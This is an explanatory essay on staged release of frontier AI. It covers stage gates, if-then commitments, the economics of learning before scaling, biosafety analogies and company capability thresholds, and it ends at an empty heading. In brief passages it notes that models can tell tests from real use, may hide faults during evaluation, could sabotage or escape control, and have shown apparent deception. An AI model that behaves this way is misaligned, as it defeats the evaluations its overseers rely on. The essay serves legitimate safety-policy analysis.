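# Graduated caution and responsible experimentation in frontier AI development

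## What it means to develop AI in stages

Graduated caution is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a company builds and releases its models in steps, tightens its safeguards as the possible harm grows, and reviews the evidence before each step. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a limit on who may use a model or better protection for the computers that hold it. The review points are called stage gates, and a model may pass one only after someone has examined evidence of a kind stated beforehand. The approach also includes responsible experimentation, in which developers learn what a possibly dangerous model can do by testing it in conditions where a failure would stay small. Most parts of the approach come from biology laboratories, drug trials, nuclear plants and aircraft makers, which worked in roughly this way before AI companies did.

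The approach applies mainly to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) uses nearly the same definition, under which a model can stop being a frontier model because better ones appear. Companies need to be able to check whether a law covers a model before they start work on it, and California's legislature chose a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later rounds of training. A single chip performing a thousand trillion calculations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many.

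The number of calculations used to train a model is easy to check, but it is only a rough stand-in for danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now also raise a model's ability by letting it compute for longer on each answer. The training total doesn't capture that gain. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model.

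### One model from start to finish

Suppose a company follows the usual steps to build a frontier model, which we'll call Juniper.

The company can set a gate before training begins. It tests Juniper's predecessors and some smaller related models, looks at how skills such as finding software flaws grew with size, and forecasts what Juniper will be able to do. The UK government recommended an assessment this early because a model can do harm even if nobody releases it. Somebody may steal its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. The evidence at this gate therefore concerns security as much as behaviour, including whether the company's computers are secure enough to hold the model it has forecast.

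The next stage is pretraining, when the model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company can save copies of Juniper along the way and test them at points fixed in advance. If Juniper can already answer questions about laboratory work halfway through as well as it was forecast to at the end, the forecast was wrong and the company has a reason to stop and improve its security before going on. Stopping at this stage leaves expensive chips idle but doesn't take anything away from customers.

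In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the company gives Juniper tasks and rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, so a company that tested Juniper only at the end of pretraining would be testing a weaker model than the one it later ships. Developers tend to alternate between training and testing during this phase, so it has a series of small gates instead of a single one.

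The main evaluation begins once training stops. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, a practice known as elicitation. The UK government suggested giving outside testers versions of the model without its safety measures, since users may find ways around them. Juniper's testers can neither show that it would help a novice make a biological weapon nor rule it out. According to Bengio and colleagues, several real developers reached the same position in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards. Even a clean result would have been limited evidence of safety, because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

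Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company that built it, is the easiest stage to overlook because there is no launch to prepare for. Yet Juniper may now be writing the company's code and running its experiments, with access to systems that are closed to outside customers. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, which excludes internal use. A separate provision requires large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

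After that, the company offers Juniper to a limited group, perhaps two hundred security firms whose identity it has checked. One of them finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals. The company fixes the fault while two hundred customers have access instead of two hundred million, which is the reason for releasing in stages. The UK government's general advice was to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones.

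With general release, anyone can use Juniper through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the company's servers. The weights stay on those servers, so the model can still be withdrawn. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market in June 2026 by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available. Withdrawal ends access but does not undo what users have already done, and a competitor may by then have trained its own model on the outputs. A released model can also face new gates, because connecting Juniper to the internet or to tools that let it act changes the risk even if the weights stay the same.

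Publishing the weights is the last step, and many developers never take it. Anyone can then download Juniper, run it out of the company's sight and alter it. Bengio and colleagues note the benefits for research and for users with few resources, but also that nobody can recall a published model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. The evidence for this step would have to cover what strangers might turn Juniper into, as well as what it does now.

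### Catastrophic risk and the if-then commitment

Most AI faults do not need gates of this kind, which exist chiefly for catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains one of the few precise definitions of that term. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

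The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it, which fits the point about stolen weights. It deliberately excludes harm that builds up across millions of small events, such as a slow loss of jobs, however large the total. It also excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, because it counts only the risk that the model adds.

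An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance that if a model crosses a certain capability threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not release the model, or even keep it.

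That final clause also affects training. If a company may not store a model with the dangerous ability, it has to stop training before the ability appears, so it needs a buffer, a warning level some distance below the threshold. A buffer is meant for cases like Juniper's surprising result halfway through pretraining.

Much of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still sign the same promise. Those who think it will arrive next year expect strong safeguards by then, while those who think it will never arrive believe they are agreeing to little more than some tests. The promise also helps testers know specifically what to look for and security staff know what they must have ready.

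*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a good objection, however. It imagines a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or pretends to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause now. Nobody made that promise, and a threshold worded as "what looks like" deception would probably have been too vague to apply. But the essay identifies a real weakness. An ability that seems alarming from a distance can seem ordinary once it arrives, and a company that writes its own thresholds may redraw them as its models approach, so its commitments restrain it only to the extent that it cannot quietly rewrite them.

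### How much proof to ask for

Any gate requires a choice about who bears the burden of proof. The company could stop only if someone shows that the next step is dangerous, or continue only if it shows that the step is safe. Environmental lawyers have long argued about this choice in debates over the precautionary principle, a name that covers two very different rules.

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of proof of harm doesn't justify inaction. Governments endorsed a form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, for threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to it, partly because it permits action under uncertainty without specifying how much. The strong version forbids any step without proof of safety. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong precaution, applied consistently, rules out every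 option, including doing nothing, since withholding a medicine or a source of power can also lead to deaths.

Frontier AI raises a more practical difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If so, the strong rule amounts to a halt to development. Some people support a halt, but it is a different policy from proceeding in stages.

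Graduated caution sits between the two because the burden of proof shifts as a model approaches a threshold. Far below the threshold, a company may go ahead unless its tests turn up a problem. Close to it, the company must either show that the dangerous ability is absent or act as though it were present, as the developers did in 2025 when they could not rule out help to novice weapon-makers. Publishing weights allows no later correction, so the standard there should come close to the strong rule. A defender of strong precaution will reply that the early steps still go ahead without proof, and that one irreversible disaster at an early step would defeat the scheme. This is correct but incomplete, because the disagreement depends on whether harm at the early steps stays small. That is a factual question about each model, which choosing a principle cannot answer.

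### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, gives the classic argument against waiting for the facts before acting. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car, whose worst problem, according to an early British royal commission, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

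AI developers face the same dilemma, but it develops faster. Before training Juniper, its developers have little more than a forecast. A year after general release, hospitals and banks may have built products on it, and repairing a fault would disrupt all of them. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This dilemma mainly concerns how slowly knowledge arrives, whereas Collingridge was mainly concerned with the loss of control over time.

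Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct and looking hard for mistakes. Developing AI in stages follows this advice fairly closely. A limited release lets developers learn about a system while it is still easy to withdraw, and with an if-then commitment they decide how to respond before the evidence comes in. When a group of scholars called for a blueprint matching possible future conditions to policy responses, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted how much it resembled the if-then commitments that Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, British officials and others had developed.

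Developing AI in stages eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Two hundred vetted customers won't try everything the general public will, and each successful release creates people who would be hurt if it were reversed. The UK government proposed a modest remedy for the second problem, which was to warn customers from the start that their access may be reduced and to prepare plans for when that happens.

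### From first policies to the White House Accord

The idea moved from company documents into public commitments, and in one case into law, within about three years.

- September 2023: Anthropic introduced the first company policy of this type. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR itself, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models.
- 27 October 2023: the UK government set out "responsible capability scaling", a menu of practices that included thresholds fixed in advance and preparations to pause. It obliged nobody to adopt them.
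- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish safety frameworks, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records.
- 29 September 2025: California enacted SB 53, which made published frameworks a legal duty for large frontier developers.
- December 2025: METR counted twelve companies with published policies.
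- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on self-regulation that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.

The spread is impressive, but not every company that signed up has published its rules. In Seoul, all sixteen companies promised, for the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. A year and a half later, only ten of them appeared on METR's December 2025 list of published policies. METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which leaves six of the sixteen that had put in writing when they would stop building a model.

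## When it pays to learn before scaling up

A company that holds a model back gives up income, and its customers go without something useful. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn in the meantime and whether they can still act on it. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land use.

### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered plans to develop wild land when the change would be permanent and nobody yet knew what the land was worth in its natural state. Leaving the land alone for now lets people decide later, with better information. The value of being able to do so is the option value of waiting. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from a different concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

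The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something precious, such as rare genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the odds are even and clearing it today is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 190 on average, so clearing it today looks better if those are the only two options. But waiting to find out is worth 230 on average, because the owner can then keep a precious forest and clear an ordinary one. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than clearing today, even to an owner who is indifferent to risk.

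A decade later, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, described the correction for ignoring future learning as a kind of tax. A planner who ignores learning values the standing forest at 190 when the right figure is 230, so a charge of 40 on clearing would lead that planner to the right decision. They also stressed that irreversibility alone doesn't rule out an action. If clearing the forest today were worth 250, the owner should clear it. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty.

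All of this assumes that information arrives even if no one cuts down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann called this "independent learning". For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without felling any trees. Under "dependent learning", information comes only from development, so some development has value as an experiment. An oil company, for instance, has to drill to find out whether a stretch of seabed holds oil. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more realistic assumption for environmental harm, but they treated the choice between the two as a question of fact. Economists who study AI disagree about which kind of learning applies to it.

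### Why a faster technology can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning it proves to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities. News of a disaster arrives at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have switched.

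Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. In their numerical example, society starts with a 20 percent estimate that a disaster will come, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the estimate is down to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. (Real safety records are harder to read.) A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds its expected loss, which is the product of four things:

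chance that a disaster is coming × yearly rate of arrival × chance of being unable to switch back × size of the lasting loss

At the start, the first three factors multiply to only 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent a year. But on Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the lasting loss in the most dangerous sectors equals about 336 years of their present output if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and about 2,050 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

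The best path is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one, because a more capable technology would do more damage in the most dangerous sectors and so reaches them later. By the model's formula, the faster-growing technology still gets its first users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its advantage becomes clear earlier.

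The dates deserve less weight than the direction of the argument. Much of the extra delay comes from setting growth at 3.8 percent, close to the 4 percent discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which the model marks down future gains and losses. Damage in the distant future therefore counts almost as much as damage today. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, so that faster growth calls for faster adoption, although a gradual path is still best. Acemoglu and Lensman called the model a first attempt and urged caution in interpreting it.

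Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since AI disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggested a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt freely while the others wait until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

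### When people learn about harm only through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumed that harm comes to light only when people use the technology. His model has two periods. If the AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds out during the first period equals the rate of adoption, from zero if nobody adopts it to certainty if everyone does.

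Suppose an AI system yields 10 per period if it is safe and loses 50 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20 percent. Full adoption then loses 2 on average in the first period, so a planner who considered only that period would refuse to release the system. But the planner learns from full adoption whether the system is safe. If a harmful system can be withdrawn, the second period is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, on average. The two periods together are worth 6, or slightly less after discounting, so the planner should release the system at once despite the expected initial loss.

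Gans compared how much AI a planner should adopt in the first period with and without the chance to learn. He calls a planner optimistic if they would adopt AI based on current information.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More | Less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| Through time or laboratory study | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

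Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman on whether information about harm depends on adoption. If it does, early use teaches people something, which can justify going faster. Otherwise, adoption adds nothing to what people will learn anyway, and only the reasons for caution remain. The strength of this conclusion depends on reversibility, since even Gans's optimistic planner slows down when adoption is permanent.

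Some harms from AI are easier to study before release than others. Gans argued that laboratory results carry over when the process under study works the same way outside, as with medicines and building materials. They carry over badly when people change their behaviour in response, as students may when a chatbot can write their essays. Specialists can test whether a model gives useful advice on weapons without releasing it to the public. This is closer to the laboratory case, but the results are less reliable if the model can tell a test from real use. Gans was mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and largely set aside catastrophic risks, where learning through use could mean learning from an actual catastrophe.

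Fisher and Hanemann had also raised the question of how much development dependent learning requires. In Gans's model, a release to 1 percent of users has a 1 percent chance of exposing a harmful system, so small trials teach very little. But if the first few users reveal most of the problems, a small trial can provide much of the information at a fraction of the risk. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argued for running small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than pausing.

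### Testing, liability and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines which rules would lead developers to test an algorithm on a small group before general release. In their model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm, and more novel algorithms have more uncertain side effects. A trial reveals the harm before it reaches everyone. But the developer bears only its own share of that harm, as one member of the population, so it skips trials that would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

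Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve this if they could always pay. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore considered capping a developer's liability at its revenue. The cap does little damage after a trial, because a developer has no reason to sell a product that it knows would cost it all its revenue. Before a trial, however, the developer ignores any possible harm above the cap and releases too readily. Mandatory trials correct this and, combined with capped liability, come close to the best outcome for society, though some low-risk products are tested needlessly. Those needless trials matter little if they are short compared with the product's useful life. Official approval without liability does worse in this model, because developers still choose designs that are too risky.

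The same economists later reached a different recommendation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). In their model, developers may sincerely expect less harm than everyone else does. Even uncapped liability then restrains them poorly, because they don't expect to pay. A regulator could tax optimists more heavily in advance, but it can't observe developers' beliefs, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to lower their tax. Under the best rule in this model, the regulator allows immediate release if uncertainty is low. Otherwise it limits the product to a trial of a set size, after which it either approves general release or orders the product withdrawn.

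This second model also includes a learning curve that can be steep at the start. The chance that a trial yields information is (n/k)^a, where n is the number of people in the trial, k is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and a is less than 1. If a is one half, a trial with 1 percent of the people needed for certainty has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and one with 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. The case for small trials depends heavily on this curve, which is assumed for AI rather than measured.

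Other economists' models favour liability more. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* found that liability and similar rules that apply after harm occurs outperform restrictions set in advance in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accepted that liability works well when developers understand the risks much better than regulators do, broadly agree with them about those risks, and must actually pay for the damage. The case for restrictions set in advance is stronger when developers are just more optimistic than regulators, or when the possible damage exceeds what developers could pay.

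### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone now is worth 10 if it is safe and −50 if it is harmful, so the average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4.

The company could run a trial first. The delay cuts the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 9, but the trial catches a harmful system 80 percent of the time, and the company then withdraws it with no further loss. The expected value of running the trial is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50, or 7.1. If the trial catches nothing, the expected value is only 3.1, less than that of immediate release, because the company loses some of the benefit to the delay and learns nothing.

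The trial breaks even when the expected harm it avoids equals the expected benefit lost to delay. A trial certain to catch a harmful system would avoid 0.1 × 50 = 5 in expected harm, while the delay loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in expected benefit. To break even, the trial therefore needs at least a 0.9/5, or 18 percent, chance of catching a harmful system, which even a fairly poor test can achieve.

The example ignores false alarms and harm during the trial, and both reduce the trial's value.

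| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release to everyone now | 4 |
| Trial that catches nothing | 3.1 |
| Trial that catches 80 percent | 7.1 |
| The same trial, with false alarms on 10 percent of safe systems | 6.3 |
| The same trial, with a tenth of the harm occurring before detection | 6.7 |
| The same trial, with both faults | 5.9 |

A false alarm makes the company abandon a safe system and lose the whole benefit of 9. If that happens to one safe system in ten, the break-even detection rate rises from 18 to about 34 percent. Harm during the trial matters less in this example, as long as it stays small. If a tenth of the harm occurs before detection, the break-even rate is 20 percent. If all of the harm occurs before detection, detection doesn't help, and the trial is again worth 3.1.

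The size of the risk affects the decision more than either fault does. If the chance of harm were 1 percent and the loss still 50, immediate release would be worth 9.4 and even a perfect trial only 8.9, so the company should skip the trial. A possible catastrophe makes testing more necessary, but it also makes a mediocre test inadequate. If the chance of harm stayed at 1 percent but the loss rose to 5,000, immediate release would have an average value of about −40, and the sensible alternative to a trial would be to release nothing. Even a trial with no false alarms and no harm during testing would then have to catch more than 82 percent of harmful systems to be better than releasing nothing.

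### Five conditions for staging

None of these economists listed the conditions under which going by stages works. Their assumptions and the arithmetic above suggest five.

1. Early harm stays bounded. If the full cost of 50 can fall during the trial, the trial saves nothing.
2. Harm shows early. A fault that takes years to appear, or that a model hides during tests, gets through the gate and lowers the detection rate.
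3. The next stage resembles the last. Suppose a trial catches 80 percent of the faults that a small group can bring out, but only a quarter of harmful systems have faults of that kind. It then catches 20 percent overall and is worth 4.1, barely more than immediate release.
4. Steps are reversible. If the company can't withdraw the system, discovering the harm doesn't prevent it.
5. The rules bind all actors. If there is an even chance that a rival will release a system with the same fault, half of the harm that the trial would have avoided happens anyway, and its value falls from 7.1 to 5.1.

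The fourth condition is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who valued waiting because some steps are permanent. They were concerned with the final step, and the condition applies to the steps before it. A permanent final step is a good reason to go in stages, but this doesn't help if the first step is also permanent, because it can't be corrected. Guerreiro and colleagues reached an extreme version of this result in 2026. In their model, a trial has no value if release is irreversible, and the regulator should simply allow or forbid the product. That is probably too strong for AI, because the company can still decide not to release the model to everyone else, even if two hundred firms keep what they learned from it forever.

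All five are matters of degree, and moderate weaknesses add up. Suppose the trial in the example catches 40 percent of harmful systems, raises false alarms on 10 percent of safe ones, and lets a tenth of the harm occur before detection. Each fault would be tolerable alone, but together they reduce the trial's value to 4.1, which barely justifies running it.

### The case against waiting

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If the trial in the example cut the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 5, running the trial would be worth 3.5 and the company should release the system at once. Gans pointed to studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience, and contrasted this evidence with the uncertainty about harm. He also cited Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became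 possible that product liability would be extended. That finding concerns liability rather than trials, so it counts more against the 2023 proposal by Guerreiro and colleagues than against staging.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that in climate policy, acting early may sink money into controls that prove unnecessary, while waiting allows warming to continue.

These objections are strongest against delay that produces no information. A six-month pause without testing resembles the trial that catches nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended policies that generate evidence, because present knowledge is limited and some harms may be irreversible. A well-designed trial is short and leaves low-risk systems alone, and its participants already receive some of the benefits. This reply to the objections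 is weaker where testing is slow, because what testers are likely to find must then justify every extra month.

Rivals who don't wait are a harder problem, because a careful company can lose customers to them without making the world any safer. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that countries need to cooperate when harm from AI crosses borders. Even without such cooperation, a company can use a trial to avoid releasing a harmful system and to warn others about a fault their systems may share. A rival has good reason to listen if the fault would hurt its own customers, but much less if it would hurt strangers.

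## Dividing systems into risk levels

Testing every system at length would waste effort on the many that are not dangerous. Regulators and companies therefore need to sort models by how much harm they could do, so that the strictest safeguards apply only to the models that need them. Several AI companies use a short scale of risk levels, an idea that comes from microbiology. In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels as loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs.

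### How biologists assign a biosafety level

Biologists start by placing the germ itself in one of four risk groups. Germs in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill. Those in group 2 can, but the illness is rarely serious and doctors can often treat or prevent it. Group 3 germs cause serious or fatal disease for which treatments may exist. Group 4 germs cause diseases that usually have no treatment or vaccine.

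The level depends on both the germ's risk group and what people plan to do with it, since both affect the danger. The US government's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2020), allows staff to handle samples from tuberculosis patients at level 2 as long as the work throws no droplets into the air. Growing the bacterium requires level 3, because a culture contains far more of it and an accident could release particles small enough to inhale.

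| Level | Typical germ | Main requirements, each level adding to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, a sink for washing hands, no food or drink |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Specially trained staff, restricted entry, a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or create droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work inside a cabinet, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
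| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, an isolated building or zone |

Risk levels work well for known germs. Tuberculosis bacteria in Boston behave much like those in Berlin, and biologists have more than a century of records on how they spread, so a new laboratory can look up the risk. The barriers also work against unknown germs, because a fine enough air filter stops an unfamiliar virus as well as a familiar one. Engineers were building the strictest laboratories years before anyone discovered Nipah virus, which scientists now study in them.

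A new germ has no records to look up. The American manual keeps a new germ at level 4 if it is closely related to one that needs level 4, until biologists have enough data to move it. The World Health Organization (WHO) also relied on what was known about related viruses in early 2020, when it advised level 2 for routine tests on the new coronavirus and level 3 for growing it. It could give that advice within weeks because scientists had already studied the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

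This reasoning can fail when an experiment changes the germ. In 2001, Australian researchers reported adding a single gene to mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice. The altered virus killed mice of a strain that normally resists mousepox, including some that the researchers had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so the result was harmless to them, but nobody could have looked up how dangerous the altered virus was beforehand. Training a frontier model is more like this experiment than like opening a vial of tuberculosis, because the developer makes something new and must then decide how dangerous it is.

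Fixed levels have critics within biology too. The WHO stopped organising its advice around the four levels in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020), though the United States kept its own four. The WHO argued that laboratories had too often matched the level to the risk group without looking at the work itself, and that high-containment buildings were expensive to run and not always necessary. It now asks each laboratory to assess its own risks, starting from core requirements that apply to all laboratories.

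### Compute, capability and risk

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the classification to models below it.

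Like California's threshold, the European one is easy to check early but only roughly indicates danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^25 calculations today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, well under the European threshold. The threshold also misses small specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models.

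In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concluded that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They advised against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

A capability threshold indicates danger more directly, because it describes what a model can do. The lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Honest testers could still disagree about how much help is significant, and they cannot settle the question before the model exists.

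A model's risk level also depends on what testers compare it with. Suppose each new model makes a weapon-maker one and a half times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, and the company strengthens its safeguards only when a new model doubles the chance. No single release would lead to stronger safeguards, yet after five releases the chance would be 7.6 times as high as at the start. A company can avoid this drift by comparing every new model with the same past baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for help to novices.

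A risk threshold is an explicit limit on how likely a given harm may be. Regulators in other industries set such limits. Aircraft designers, for example, aim to keep any failure that would destroy the plane to about one in a billion flight hours. Suppose an AI company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. It estimates that 50 people a year would attempt such an attack, and that the model without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then 50 × 0.001, or 0.05 a year, which is 500 times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to prevent 499 of every 500 of these extra successes.

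If only five people a year would try, the safeguards need to stop 49 out of 50. How strong the safeguards must be therefore depends on how many people would try, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accepted that such estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommended that companies set risk limits, use them to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

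This division of labour is sensible, mostly because it shows how much risk is being accepted. A company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help has already accepted some chance of a mass killing, whether or not anyone has calculated it. An explicit limit lets outsiders argue about that chance. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to set the limit, since it determines how much danger to impose on other people.

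### Where three companies draw their lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. The entries below for OpenAI come from its April 2025 framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting. Those for Google DeepMind come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI divides its thresholds into High, which calls for safeguards before release, and Critical, which calls for them during development as well.

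| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices with such training | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | Critical: lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | No separate level |
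| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without people | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's researchers and engineers, or doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any Google team working to improve AI |
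| Loss of control | Could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No High or Critical level | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Manipulation of people | No separate threshold | No High or Critical level | Large, systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

OpenAI and Anthropic could classify the same model differently. A model that worked as a strong engineering assistant to every researcher would be High at OpenAI but would not reach Anthropic's research threshold. A model that doubled the pace of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of one of the two alternative tests for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The other test is a research agent better than any human scientist.

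The companies also differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and handles legal definitions in separate documents. California's legal definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Two models that their developers report as below a catastrophic threshold may therefore not be equally safe.

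### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

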